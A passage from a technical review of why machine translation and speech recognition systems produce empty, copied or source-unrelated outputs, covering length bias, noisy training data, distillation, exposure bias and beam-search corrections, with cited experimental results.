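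Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, found that smoothing made empty outputs more common mainly by lowering the scores of full translations. In their German–English system, the average log-probability of a reference token fell from −0.40 to −0.51. The score of a typical 20-word translation therefore fell from −8.0 to −10.2, while the empty output's score fell only from −8.9 to −9.4, leaving the empty output with the higher score. With a beam of 512, the share of empty outputs rose from 43.0% to 52.5%.

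The effect of smoothing varies between datasets. In *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, Peters and Martins (2021) counted how often the empty output was more probable than the output of beam search with a beam of 5. Smoothing raised the figure from 8% to 22% for German–English and from 9% to 54% for Romanian–English. In *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, Riley and Chiang (2022) report that smoothing made very little difference to length bias in models trained on TED talks.

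Peters and Martins also replaced the network's last layer with entmax, a function that can give unlikely tokens a probability of exactly zero. Without smoothing, the empty output scored higher than the beam output in fewer than 1% of cases in each of the six translation directions they tested, and BLEU also improved.

### One end token for every length

Smoothing can't explain why 43% of the outputs from Shi and colleagues' unsmoothed model were empty. They had removed all empty sentences from the training data, so the end token never came first and should have been among the least likely first tokens. But its log-probability in that position was −8.9, compared with −27.5 for the least likely word, which made it roughly a hundred million times as probable as that word.

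Shi and colleagues attribute this to the use of the same end token for sentences of every length. The network stores one vector for this token and uses it at every step, so making it probable after 20 words also raises its probability before the first word. The effect should be stronger when the right length is hard to predict. To test this, they trained an English–German model only on pairs whose target length was among the most common half for that source length. The share of empty outputs dropped from 42.5% to 1.0%.

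They also gave each sentence length its own end token. For German–English, this reduced empty outputs from 52.5% to 2.5%, though they exempted the new tokens from label smoothing, which may account for some of the change. The outputs were still 74% as long as the references. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) notes that once the empty output is eliminated, the mode may be a single word followed by the end token.

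### Training against early stopping

Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho (2021), in *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, measure the problem by cutting a reference off at each possible point and checking whether the model assigns a higher probability to ending there than to the whole correct remainder. The oversmoothing rate is the share of points where it does, and it ranged from 34% to 56% in the translation systems they tested.

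To reduce the rate, they added a penalty to the training objective, the oversmoothing loss:

(1/|y|) Σ_t max(0, log P(end | y_<t, x) − log P(y_t … y_|y| | y_<t, x) + m)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the reference and m is a small margin. The penalty at each position is zero if the correct remainder scores higher than the end token by at least m. Otherwise, training lowers the probability of stopping there and raises that of the remainder.

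With a strong penalty, the rate fell to between 3% and 17%, and output length stayed nearly constant as the beam grew. The models' overall fit to the references barely changed, which supports Sountsov and Sarawagi's argument that ordinary training does little to rule out early stopping. Translations from large beams improved but were still worse than those from smaller beams, and translations at the usual small beam sizes didn't improve. Kulikov and colleagues call the effectiveness of small beams a mystery.

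### Correcting the score

Most systems change the search score and leave the model unchanged. Here, s is an output's log-probability, n is its length in tokens, and L is a length predicted from the source.

| Correction | Score |
|---|---|
| Length normalisation | s / n |
| Google's version, with adjustable a | s / ((5 + n)^a / 6^a) |
| Word reward | s + γn |
| Bounded word reward | s + r × min(n, L) |
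| BP-Norm | s / n + min(0, 1 − L/n) |

In the opening example, the empty output scores higher than the translation, with a log-probability of −6.9 against −7.1. Length normalisation changes the translation's score to −0.36 and leaves the empty output at −6.9. A reward of 0.1 per token instead gives the translation −5.1 and the empty output −6.8, so the translation scores higher with either correction. A reward of 0.105 would cancel the log-probability that each token loses to label smoothing.

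Murray and Chiang tuned γ on a small set of sentences, raising it when outputs were shorter than the references and lowering it when they were longer. The best value ranged from 0.35 to 1.20 across their systems and beam sizes. Their Russian–English results cover the widest range of beams:

| Beam size | BLEU, uncorrected | BLEU, length normalisation | BLEU, word reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 26.5 |
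| 150 | 22.5 | 26.3 | 26.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 25.3 | 25.7 |

With a beam of 1,000, 37.3% of the uncorrected outputs were empty. Between the narrowest and widest beams, the uncorrected system lost 21 points on the whole test set but less than two on sentences of up to ten words. Brevity therefore accounts for nearly all of the loss. With the word reward, the score still dropped by almost a point, which must have another cause because those outputs were slightly longer than the references.

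Yang and colleagues' bounded reward stops growing once an output reaches its predicted length, and their BP-Norm penalises outputs shorter than that. On Chinese–English, BP-Norm scored 35.8 BLEU with beams of about 15 and 36.2 with beams of about 40, so widening the beam now helped. Plain normalisation scored 34.1 and 34.3. Some of that gap came from stopping the search too soon, since a normalised score can still rise after the first output finishes. A better stopping rule added about 0.9 points. BP-Norm also copies the form of BLEU's own brevity penalty, which may give it an advantage when outputs are scored with BLEU.

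### Unrelated outputs of the right length

These corrected scores depend only on the output's log-probability, its length and the predicted length. If two outputs for the same source have the same number of tokens, every correction in the table leaves their order unchanged. So when a fluent but unrelated sentence outscores a correct translation of the same length, length bias can't be the reason, and correcting for length won't help. The experiment with 30-token GPT-2 continuations showed that likelihood and quality can diverge at a fixed length. Eikema and Aziz cite that result as evidence that length is only part of the problem with searching for the mode.

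Length bias could still contribute when the unrelated output is short. "The staff were very friendly and helpful" has few tokens, which gives it an advantage over the translation of a long sentence about hotel rooms. A length correction might reverse that ranking, but it doesn't always put the right output first. In the French-to-German example, the English sentence ranked first even though the score included a length penalty.

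Riley and Chiang's main experiment produced short outputs and unrelated content together. They cut off the end of every source sentence, in training and in testing, and kept the full translations as references. As they removed more of the source, outputs from wide beams became much too short, and greedy search produced outputs that were too long. The content also drifted further from the reference and became duller. A length correction could fix the length of these outputs but couldn't supply the content of the missing words.

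## Training data as the explanation

The model may have learned from bad training pairs to produce unrelated outputs of the right length, which length bias can't explain. Developers collect much of their data by automatically matching web pages in two languages, and many of the resulting pairs are not translations. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, examined 200 German–English pairs from a raw web crawl and found only 23% acceptable. In 41% of the pairs, the sentences were not translations of each other, and in 4% the target simply repeated the source. Much of the rest was in the wrong language.

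### How a rare copy can outscore a translation

Suppose that 1% of the training targets are copies of their source. A well-fitted model then gives a probability of about 0.01 to starting the output with the first word of the source. Once the output has begun as a copy, there is only one way to continue, so each later token may have a probability of 0.99. A copy of twenty tokens therefore has a probability of about 0.008. A translation has many acceptable wordings, which share the probability between them. If the best one also has twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, its probability is about 0.0008, a tenth of the copy's. A length correction wouldn't change their ranking, because both are the same length.

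A narrow beam usually avoids the copy because the copy starts with a much lower score than the translation. In this example, the copy's score passes the translation's only at the fourteenth token, and by then a small beam will probably have dropped the copy. Copying can be the single most likely output even for a perfectly fitted model. *Making the Most of your Model* points out that 1% of copies in the training data is enough to cause this once a source has more than 100 equally likely translations. The same arithmetic applies to any wrong target that recurs word for word, such as a copyright notice.

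### Copied output

In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Ott, Auli and colleagues found this pattern in real systems. They first noticed it when they plotted random samples by probability and BLEU score. For one English sentence about a television series, a cluster of samples had very high probability but almost no overlap with the French reference, because the model had repeated the English.

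A target counted as a copy if it shared at least half of its vocabulary with the source. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of the pairs in two standard training sets were copies. Copies made up 2.6% of the English–French system's output with greedy search and 3.5% with a beam of 20. The model started copies about as often as they occurred in the training data, but after roughly three tokens it continued them with near certainty.

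To test whether the copies caused the damage, Ott and colleagues trained English–German models on 270,000 pairs that contained none, then replaced a random share of the targets with their sources. Without added copies, wider beams improved the translations. With 1% copies, a beam of 20 lost 3.3 BLEU, and with 10%, every beam size except greedy search lost more than half its BLEU score. The search already divided each candidate's score by its length, so length bias is an unlikely cause. The decoding method also affects how often models copy. Müller and Sennrich (2021) report in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* that when about 10% of the training data were copies, about half of beam search's outputs were copies of the source, compared with fewer than a tenth for MBR decoding.

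Khayrallah and Koehn compared untranslated copies of source sentences with other kinds of training noise in a German–English system that scored 27.2 BLEU when trained on clean data. Adding copies equal to 5% of the clean data cut the score to 17.6, and at 20% the system copied 60% of the test sentences exactly. Misaligned pairs, which they made by shuffling the targets, did much less harm. Even when they added as many shuffled pairs as clean ones, the score fell only to 25.3.

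Copied outputs do little to support bad data as the explanation for detached outputs, because a copy is as closely related to the source as an output can be. Noise that pairs unrelated sentences hardly affected the average BLEU score, probably because each shuffled target occurred only once, so no single wrong sentence gained much probability. The average could also have hidden a few detached outputs.

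### Repeated targets and detached output

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, varied how often the wrong sentences repeated. They added 21,000 wrong pairs to 160,000 pairs from transcribed talks and trained a separate model for each pattern of noise. They then had each model translate the same 21 test sentences and judged the results by hand. These are the German–English figures:

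| Wrong pairs added | Severely wrong outputs | Repetitive outputs | BLEU on ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 33.7 |
| All sources and targets different | 7 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 33.8 |
| 21 targets, each with 1,000 different sources | 9 of 21 | 1 of 21 | 33.3 |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different targets | Not reported | 16 of 21 | 34.0 |

When the training data repeated targets, eight of the nine severely wrong outputs were exact copies of a training target, although the model had never seen the test sentences. For a German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation in future, it produced a sentence about a football player who had never experienced such a victory. When the data repeated sources, which were the test sentences themselves, the model had learned to associate each one with a thousand different translations and mostly produced repetitive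 loops. Another model, trained on 21 wrong pairs repeated 1,000 times each, memorised them.

The ordinary BLEU score barely changed, so a standard evaluation would have missed the problem. The ordinary test set consisted of talks, while the noisy sources came from another collection, and the model may have learned to associate text like the noisy sources with the wrong targets. One badly aligned website could have a similar effect on a real system. But 21 sentences is a small sample, and the noise made up 12% of the data. The effect was also weaker from English to German, where repeated targets caused only two severely wrong outputs. Raunak and colleagues didn't compare beam sizes.

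In a few cases, researchers have traced detached outputs to real training data. Guerreiro and colleagues found that multilingual translation models translated many different source sentences into the same toxic sentences, mainly in languages with little data. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic text. They searched the web crawls that the training data came from and found reference translations that matched these outputs exactly.

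### Stock phrases in speech recognition

The clearest link between learned phrases, output unrelated to the input and beam size comes from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper 301,317 recordings without speech, and it produced words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of these outputs. Others credited a subtitling community, which suggests that the phrases came from video subtitles in the training data.

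The researchers then added noise before or after recordings of speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly. With greedy search, 19.5% of the results contained a loop or a known stock phrase, compared with 28.2% with a beam of 5. Stock phrases accounted for the whole increase, rising from about 5% of all files to 15%, while loops stayed at about 15%. The detector would have missed any invented text that was neither a loop nor on the list of stock phrases.

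### Memorised examples and small changes to the input

Raunak and colleagues also propose that models are most prone to producing text unrelated to the source on rare examples they have memorised. They trained ten models on random subsets of the talks. A pair's memorisation value is how much better the models that saw it in training translated it than those that didn't. They took the 100 pairs with the highest values and 100 random ones, and inserted a common word at the start of each source. They counted a hallucination when the original translation was reasonable and the new one had almost no overlap with it.

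At least one of the 30 inserted words had this effect on 51 of the memorised sources, compared with one of the random sources. The gap shrank to 8 against 4 when the researchers counted only exact reproductions of the reference as memorised. The memorised pairs were also unusual, such as a line consisting of "gobble" four times, for which even a small change can remove all overlap. Guerreiro and colleagues note that this kind of test doesn't directly measure detachment from the source.

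### Distillation and back-translation

Developers often train models on the output of other models, which can spread or multiply bad pairs. In sequence-level distillation, a small student model learns from translations by a larger teacher model. In back-translation, a model translates target-language text into the source language to create extra training pairs.

Raunak and colleagues looked for sentences that appeared as the translation of several sources and were among the 1% least similar in meaning to their source. The original talks contained 41 suspicious pairs. When the talks were retranslated, a model trained on clean data produced 120, and the model trained with repeated targets produced 688.

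For back-translation, the researchers translated a million English sentences by random sampling. The model trained with repeated targets produced 7,280 suspicious pairs. This is probably an undercount, because the detector could flag at most 10,000 and 176,184 translations appeared with more than one source. Sampling doesn't search for probable outputs, so the model itself must have given the wrong sentences a lot of probability, and training data this bad can produce unrelated translations even without beam search.

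Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained students on such data, which Raunak and colleagues had not done. They used five language pairs with 12 to 48 million training examples each, and compared each student with a model of the same size trained on the original data. Students produced 31% more repetitive outputs on average, though the figure varied widely between language pairs. They also produced 14% more detached outputs, defined as poor translations that a model gave at least five times. For English–German, the rate of detached outputs was 0.65% for the student, 0.56% for the comparison model and 0.70% for the teacher.

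On the worst training pairs, however, students translated better than both other models, because the teacher had already replaced many bad targets with better ones. Giving the teacher a wider beam reduced the students' repetitive outputs but had little effect on those detached from the source. Dankers and Raunak briefly retrained the teacher on pairs whose targets it could reproduce almost exactly and with high confidence. This cut the students' repetitive outputs by 59%, while retraining on random pairs increased them by 10%.

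Distillation doesn't always pass on a teacher's faults. Guerreiro and colleagues tested a distilled model that repeated some of its teacher's toxic outputs but hallucinated in only 2.4% of translations for low-resource languages, compared with 11.2% for the teacher. The distilled model also had a different design and training data more evenly balanced between languages, so distillation may not explain the lower rate. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for language models that continue text, students memorised less than half as much training text as models trained directly. The paper's main method trains the student to match the teacher's token probabilities. Training on the teacher's outputs instead passed on 2.7 times as many examples that only the teacher had memorised.

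Student models may also do better with several translations of each source sentence. In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) gave students ten teacher translations per sentence instead of one. In most language pairs, fewer of the students' outputs had a meaning far from the reference, according to an automatic similarity measure. The exception was English to Bambara, a language of Mali that the teacher translated poorly. Ten beam-search candidates led to more such outputs than one, perhaps because the search had to include unlikely candidates to reach ten. The measure can't reliably distinguish outputs unrelated to the source from ordinary bad translations.

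### What filtering removes

Filtering the training data works well against copies. Ott and colleagues scored 5.9 million English–German pairs with a model trained on cleaner text and kept about 4 million. They also tried discarding any finished candidate translation that shared at least half its words with the source. Each method removed much of the quality loss from wide beams, and the two together gave the best result, 0.5 BLEU above the original system.

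Misaligned sentence pairs are harder to catch, especially when both sentences are on the same topic. In *How to Learn in a Noisy World?*, Meng, Wu and Monz (2024) simulated such pairs and found that widely used filters had limited success in detecting them. Their alternative keeps the pairs but gradually gives the model's own predictions more weight than the reference during training. This improved translation on both simulated and real web data.

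Filtering can also remove the cases a model needs to learn from. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, argues that this happens when developers train student models on Whisper's transcripts. They delete the invented sentences along with the recordings, so the student almost never sees audio whose correct transcript is empty.

Adding recordings without speech to the training data can make a model less likely to invent words, but also more likely to miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper trained this way produced words for 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 80.7% for the model it was built on. It also recognised only 41.1% of stock phrases that someone had spoken, compared with 69.8% for the standard large model. Zolkepli therefore added recordings of a synthetic voice speaking the same phrases. The best resulting model recognised 82.7% of the phrases and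 produced words on 2.4% of silent clips, down from 61.9%. It still produced words on 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.

### Detached output without bad pairs

Clean training data doesn't prevent a system from producing text unrelated to the input when the input is unfamiliar. When Koehn and Knowles gave a film subtitle to a translation system trained on the Koran, it produced "Take heed of your own souls". The system could have learned that sentence from good translations, and removing bad pairs from its training data wouldn't have taught it to translate subtitles.

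Broader data may help more in such cases. Guerreiro and colleagues found that large multilingual models did not consistently hallucinate more on medical text than on Wikipedia text, unlike the smaller, single-domain models in earlier research. They suggest that the models' 7.5 billion training pairs, drawn from across the web, included at least some text on most subjects.

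## Early mistakes as the explanation

A model trained only on good translations can still produce detached outputs when the source is unfamiliar. One proposed reason is exposure bias, which arises because the model trains on correct prefixes but has to continue its own in use. The explanation has four steps:

1. In training, every prefix is a reliable guide to the next word, so the model learns to rely on it, perhaps more than on the source.
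2. In use, the model sometimes starts with a wrong word, especially when the source is unfamiliar.
3. It continues from that word as it would from a correct one. The result is fluent, and the later words lose little probability by ignoring the source.
4. A narrow beam often drops the wrong start because its first word scores badly. A wide beam can keep it until the later words have made up the difference.

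As with copied outputs, a translation that starts wrongly can become more probable than the correct one only if its later tokens are together more probable than the correct translation's later tokens. If they are less probable, the correct translation's lead in probability grows, and no beam size can reverse it.

Only the fourth step depends on the beam size. When the wrong word is the most probable first word, greedy search picks it too.

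### Detached output on unfamiliar text

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this explanation with German–English Transformers trained on medical text. The models translated other medical text, as well as text from four domains they had not been trained on (software, law, the Koran and subtitles). Two native German speakers rated the translations for fluency and adequacy. Wang and Sennrich counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but inadequate.

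With a beam of 4, this was true of 1–2% of the medical translations and 33–35% of the others. The lower figure in each range is for a model trained with label smoothing. Given the German for "We found him", a model produced "Do not pass it." A Koran verse about not listening to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines", which resembles the wording of a medicine leaflet. The raters could choose only adequate, partially adequate or inadequate, so the counts may include some translations that were badly wrong but on the right subject.

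Wang and Sennrich then compared the probabilities the model gives to correct translations and unrelated ones. They paired each reference with a "distractor", a random sentence of the same length from the medical test set. They had the model score both texts given the original source, then averaged the token probabilities at each position. On unfamiliar sources, the references' tokens were clearly more probable only at the first few positions. After that, the distractors' tokens were about as probable, and possibly more so.

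The distractors are random sentences, so if they score as well as the reference on average after the first few tokens, some unrelated sentences will score much better. This is a problem because decoding searches for the highest-scoring sentence. With medical sources, the later positions showed a similar trend, but the first few tokens of the references were far more probable than those of the distractors, so a wrong start was much less likely to stay on the beam or win.

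In the comparison on unfamiliar text, the distractors were medical sentences, which the model had learned to write, while the references contained legal or religious wording that it had rarely seen. The familiar wording could raise the distractors' scores even if the model made full use of the source. The results therefore show that unrelated sentences can score competitively with correct ones, but not that reliance on the prefix is the reason. A more direct test is to measure the source's influence on each prediction, as in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020).

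### Minimum risk training

If exposure bias causes detached outputs, training a model on its own translations should reduce them. Wang and Sennrich did this with minimum risk training (MRT), which they applied to models that had already had ordinary training. MRT minimises the expected error, or risk:

R = Σ_(x,y) Σ_(ỹ ∈ S(x)) Q(ỹ|x) Δ(ỹ, y)

Q(ỹ|x) = P(ỹ|x)^α / Σ_(y′ ∈ S(x)) P(y′|x)^α

For each source x with reference y, the program samples a small set S(x) of translations from the model, four in this case. Δ is the error of a sampled translation ỹ, here one minus its smoothed sentence-level BLEU score. Q is the model's probability for that translation, rescaled so that the probabilities in the set add up to one. Training shifts probability from the samples with large errors to those with small ones. The setting α controls how much the original probabilities count. Wang and Sennrich used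 0.005, which makes the four values of Q almost equal at first. Every prefix in a sampled translation comes from the model itself, as it does when the model is used to translate.

Minimum risk training (MRT) barely changed the BLEU score on medical text of the model trained with label smoothing, from 58.9 to 58.8, but raised its average on the other texts from 11.2 to 12.0. On those texts, the share of outputs detached from the input fell from 33% to 26% with label smoothing and from 35% to 29% without it. Both reductions were statistically significant, based on 500 rated translations per system. MRT also raised the probabilities of later tokens more for the references than for the distractors, as the early-mistakes explanation predicts.

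Sometimes MRT replaced an output unrelated to the source with one that was visibly bad. For the Koran verse, the new model produced "Do not apply to dleugner", where the last word is a mangled piece of the German for "denier". The raters found this less fluent than the warning about machines, but Wang and Sennrich reasonably consider it an improvement because it is at least an attempt at translating the source.

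The experiment doesn't isolate exposure bias, because MRT changes two things at once. It trains the model on its own prefixes, and it scores whole translations against the reference, so an unrelated sentence counts as a large error however fluent it is. Preference training, a newer method that learns from comparisons between whole outputs, has the same problem. A cleaner test would train the model on its own prefixes but keep the usual per-token loss.

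### Detached output at each beam size

Wang and Sennrich also varied the beam size on the unfamiliar texts. These are the results for the model with label smoothing:

| Beam size | Detached, ordinary training | Detached, with MRT | BLEU, ordinary training | BLEU, with MRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 24% | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 33% | 26% | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 39% | 32% | 9.4 | 10.9 |

This is direct evidence that a wider beam produces more detached outputs. Length bias is unlikely to be the main reason, since the search divided each score by the output's length. BLEU would have been misleading at small beam sizes, because going from greedy search to a beam of 4 raised the ordinary model's BLEU score by 0.6 points even though the share of detached outputs rose from 27% to 33%.

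But most of the failure is already present with greedy search (a beam of 1), where the ordinary model's rate of unrelated outputs is more than two-thirds of its rate at a beam of 50. For most of these sources, then, the failure began with the model's first choices, and a wide search only added to it. Even with both MRT and greedy search, almost a quarter of the outputs were unrelated to the source.

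The figures for beams of 1 and 50 come from only 200 translations per system. The ordinary model's rise from 27% to 39% is unlikely to be due to chance, but MRT's three-point advantage with greedy search could easily be.

Wang and Sennrich also report that MRT made the label-smoothed model less sensitive to beam size, with detached outputs increasing by a third instead of 44% as the beam widened. But without label smoothing, the rate rose by nine percentage points under both training methods, from 28% to 37% with ordinary training and from 24% to 33% with MRT. MRT reduced detached outputs at every beam size, but there is little evidence that it also reduced the effect of widening the beam.

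### Improbable first tokens

Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, examined the outputs of wide beam search in translation, summarisation and image captioning. For each token, they measured the discrepancy gap, which is how far the token's log-probability fell below that of the most probable token at that point. In a French translation of "How are you?" that begins with "comment", the most probable next word is "vas". The word "venu" is a tenth as probable, so its gap is 2.3. Each token that greedy search chooses has a gap of zero.

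Wider beams added large gaps at the start of the outputs but hardly changed the later positions. A beam of 5 began 386 of 3,003 English–German translations with a token that greedy search would not have chosen. Of these, 200 scored better than the greedy translation and 169 scored worse. As the beam grew further, nearly all the additional translations that began this way scored worse than the greedy ones. Cohen's thesis, *Empirical Models of Heuristic Search in AI Planning and Neural Sequence Decoding* (2021), contains the full results. For image captions, going from greedy search to a beam of 100 lowered the average log-probability of the first two tokens from −1.48 to −2.07 but raised the total for the remaining tokens from −6.98 to −4.02. Output B in the opening worked example also had the higher total probability because its almost certain second word made up for a less probable first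 one.

One of Cohen's examples comes close to a detached output. The summariser, trained to write headlines for news articles, sometimes produced a day of the week followed by "sports scoreboard". This happened for none of the 1,751 test articles with a beam of 3, but for 17 with a beam of 25 and 19 with a beam of 100. No reference summary contained the phrase. The training data had 2,971 articles with this kind of headline, and all but nine mentioned the day in their headline. All the affected test articles also mentioned the day in their generated headline. Apparently, if an article mentioned a weekday, a wide beam could keep that weekday as a first word, and the rest of the phrase followed with high probability.

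Cohen and Beck then stopped the search from considering any token whose gap exceeded a fixed limit, which they chose using separate data. For English–German, the limit was 1.5, so a token had to be at least 22% as probable as the most probable one.

| BLEU, English to | Best ordinary result | Ordinary search, k = 250 | Limited gap, k = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 26.1 | 21.4 | 26.3 |
| French | 40.8 | 35.0 | 41.1 |
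| Chinese | 33.2 | 29.6 | 33.5 |

A simpler rule that allowed only the two or three most probable continuations of each prefix worked about as well. The search already used length normalisation, and average output length changed little with beam size, except that French translations were 9% shorter at the widest beam. Copying also cannot be the only cause, because none of the Chinese outputs were copies.

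The success of the limit is strong evidence for the fourth step of the explanation, in which a wide beam keeps an improbable start, but it does little to explain why the later tokens were so probable. Cohen suggests exposure bias and label bias as possible reasons, and bad training data can have the same effect. On the English–German test set, the copied outputs probably came from copies in the training data, and the limit cut their number at a beam of 250 from 567 to 55.

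The limit also improved scores by at most a fraction of a point at ordinary beam sizes. It can't remove a wrong first word to which the model assigns the highest probability, and this is the relevant error for the detached outputs that Wang and Sennrich found with greedy search. Cohen and Beck tested their systems on standard test sets and did not count detached outputs.

### Penalising uneven surprisal

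If wide beams do harm by accepting very improbable tokens, a search could penalise such tokens directly. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, reached this idea by asking what beam search would be looking for if its usual output were the intended answer. They start from surprisal, the negative log-probability of a token:

u_t = −log P(y_t | y_<t, x)

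An improbable token has a high surprisal, and the sum of the surprisals is the output's negative log-probability. Meister and colleagues then search for the output with the highest value of

log P(y|x) − λ Σ_t (u_t − m_t)²

Here m_t is the lowest surprisal available at step t, so the term in brackets is Cohen and Beck's discrepancy gap. λ controls the size of the penalty. When λ is zero, the best output is the mode. As λ grows without limit, the penalty rules out any departure from the most probable token, so the best output is the one that greedy search finds. Meister and colleagues prove this and a similar result for beam search, where the penalty applies to whole sets of k prefixes.

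Meister and colleagues connect the penalty to uniform information density, a hypothesis from the study of human language. It holds that speakers who can express the same message in several ways prefer the one that spreads the information most evenly. In "How big is the family that you cook for?", the optional word "that" signals the start of a clause before its content arrives. Without it, "you" both signals the clause and begins its content, so its surprisal is higher. They suggest that beam search works well partly because it favours text that spreads information evenly.

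They also tried simpler penalties, such as the variance of the surprisals or the sum of their squares. The sum of squares can correct an early mistake that length normalisation can't. For example, two outputs might each have twenty tokens. The correct one has a surprisal of 0.5 at every token, for a total of 10. The detached one has a surprisal of 4 at the first token and 0.2 at each of the others, for a total of 7.8, so an ordinary search selects it. The squares add up to 5.0 for the correct output and 16.8 for the detached one. With λ at 0.5, half of each sum is added to the original total, giving 12.5 and 16.2, so the search selects the correct output.

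In translation experiments, exact search with the greedy penalty came close to the quality of a well-tuned beam search, and outputs with more even surprisal had higher BLEU scores. Meister and colleagues also combined several penalties and used them in beam search on 1,000 English–French sentences:

| Beam size | BLEU, no correction | BLEU, length normalisation | BLEU, combined penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
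| 5 | 36.4 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
| 100 | 32.8 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| 500 | 14.7 | 35.1 | 36.4 |

The penalties nearly eliminated the harm from wide beams, but length normalisation had already removed most of it. At a beam of 500, normalisation recovered about 20 points and the penalties just over one more. In Machine Translation Weekly's *Beam Search and Models' Surprisal*, the translation researcher Jindřich Libovický suspects that even this difference comes from a poorly tuned length correction. Libovický also points out that beam search is the exact solution to infinitely many other objectives, so the proof doesn't single out surprisal. The link to human preferences also assumes that a translation model's surprisals behave like an ordinary language model's, and Libovický had seen no study establishing this.

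Detached outputs raise a further difficulty, because uniform information density concerns different ways of saying the same thing. Meister and colleagues argue that probable outputs for one source roughly meet this condition because they are all relevant to the source, but a detached output is not. If an unrelated sentence has evenly probable tokens, a penalty on uneven surprisal will not penalise it.

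### Whether mistakes accumulate

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, doubted that models' early mistakes lead to further errors as much as people assumed, which would weaken this explanation. Translations into English are usually less accurate towards the end, possibly because of earlier errors. If so, a model that writes from right to left should do worse on the left half of the sentence, because it writes that half last. But for German–English, such a model scored 9.4 BLEU on the left half and 7.8 on the right. In Japanese, the right half was more accurate whichever direction the model wrote in. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to sentence structure, which makes the beginning of an English sentence and the end of a Japanese one easier to predict.

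The study did find that errors accumulate to some extent. When an English–Chinese model was given the correct prefix at every step, the half of the translation it wrote first improved by 1.7 points and the half it wrote second by 2.6. The study concluded that earlier errors matter, but less than the literature suggested.

Wang and Sennrich reply that the effect depends on the text. MRT brought no benefit on familiar medical text but helped on unfamiliar text, so a study of familiar text alone would find little wrong with ordinary training. Wu and colleagues also measured only average accuracy, which can hide outputs unrelated to the input.

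He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, ran a more direct test on models that continue Wikipedia articles. They gave a model either a human-written prefix or one it had generated, and compared the continuations. On automatic measures, the human-written prefix improved the results by only about 1–3%. Human raters scored the continuations of human-written prefixes about 1% higher for quality and 3% higher for consistency with the preceding text. Neither gap grew clearly as the prefix got longer. Shuffling the words of a human-written prefix did much more damage, but the damage faded as the model kept writing, an effect that He and colleagues call self-recovery.

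Self-recovery is less reassuring in translation. A model that continues an article succeeds if it gets back to sensible text, whatever that text is about. A translation model that starts with "Do not" and recovers its fluency may produce "Do not drive or use machines", even if that is unrelated to the source. He et al. chose open-ended text because they expected exposure bias to be easier to see there, but models for that task have no source text to match. He et al. also sampled tokens at random, so their results don't cover beam search.

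Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, defend the opposite view with a result from imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert's actions. If a model's average error per token is ε when the prefixes are correct, its total error over T tokens of its own text lies between Tε, which means that errors don't accumulate, and T²ε, the worst case. For a text of twenty tokens, the upper bound is twenty times the lower.

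Arora and colleagues measured this with a small version of GPT-2 that continued Wikipedia text for up to 512 tokens. The total error grew almost in proportion to the square of the text's length. It exceeded the lower limit by 61% with greedy search, 70% with a beam of 5 and 39% with random sampling, so searching for probable text made the problem worse. But they had to use another version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, as a stand-in for the true probabilities. The text from greedy and beam search was also extremely repetitive, so it is hard to know how far the stand-in's probabilities can be trusted on it, or whether exposure bias caused the repetition.

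Work on newer models suggests that the size of the effect varies with the task:

- **Reasoning:** *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports that errors built up quickly when a small language model, trained on a larger model's reasoning, continued its own text.
- **Images and text:** *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compares the error of a distilled model on correct prefixes with its error on its own, and finds that the gap widens with length.
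- **Audio:** In *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025), beam search gave considerably worse results than predictions from correct prefixes, although the paper cites evidence that text models suffer little from the same problem.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the common calculation that a 1% chance of error per token leaves a 37% chance of getting 100 tokens right. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a Transformer can attend to its earlier output, and error rates sometimes fall later in a text.

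Training a model on its own prefixes can also hurt its performance. *S$^2$LMR* (2026) describes a system that retrieves passages from long documents in several steps. Versions trained on correct and on predicted prefixes performed almost equally well at the document length used in training. On longer documents, the version trained on predicted prefixes got worse faster, so the developers kept the correct prefixes.

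## Common phrases as the explanation

A model can also rank an unrelated output highest without making an early mistake, because some sentences are fairly probable whatever the source is. A search for the most probable output favours such sentences, even if every training pair they come from is correct.

### How common an output is and how well it fits

Let P(y) be the probability of an output when the source is unknown, which is the average of P(y|x) over all the sources the model might receive. The likelihood then splits into two parts:

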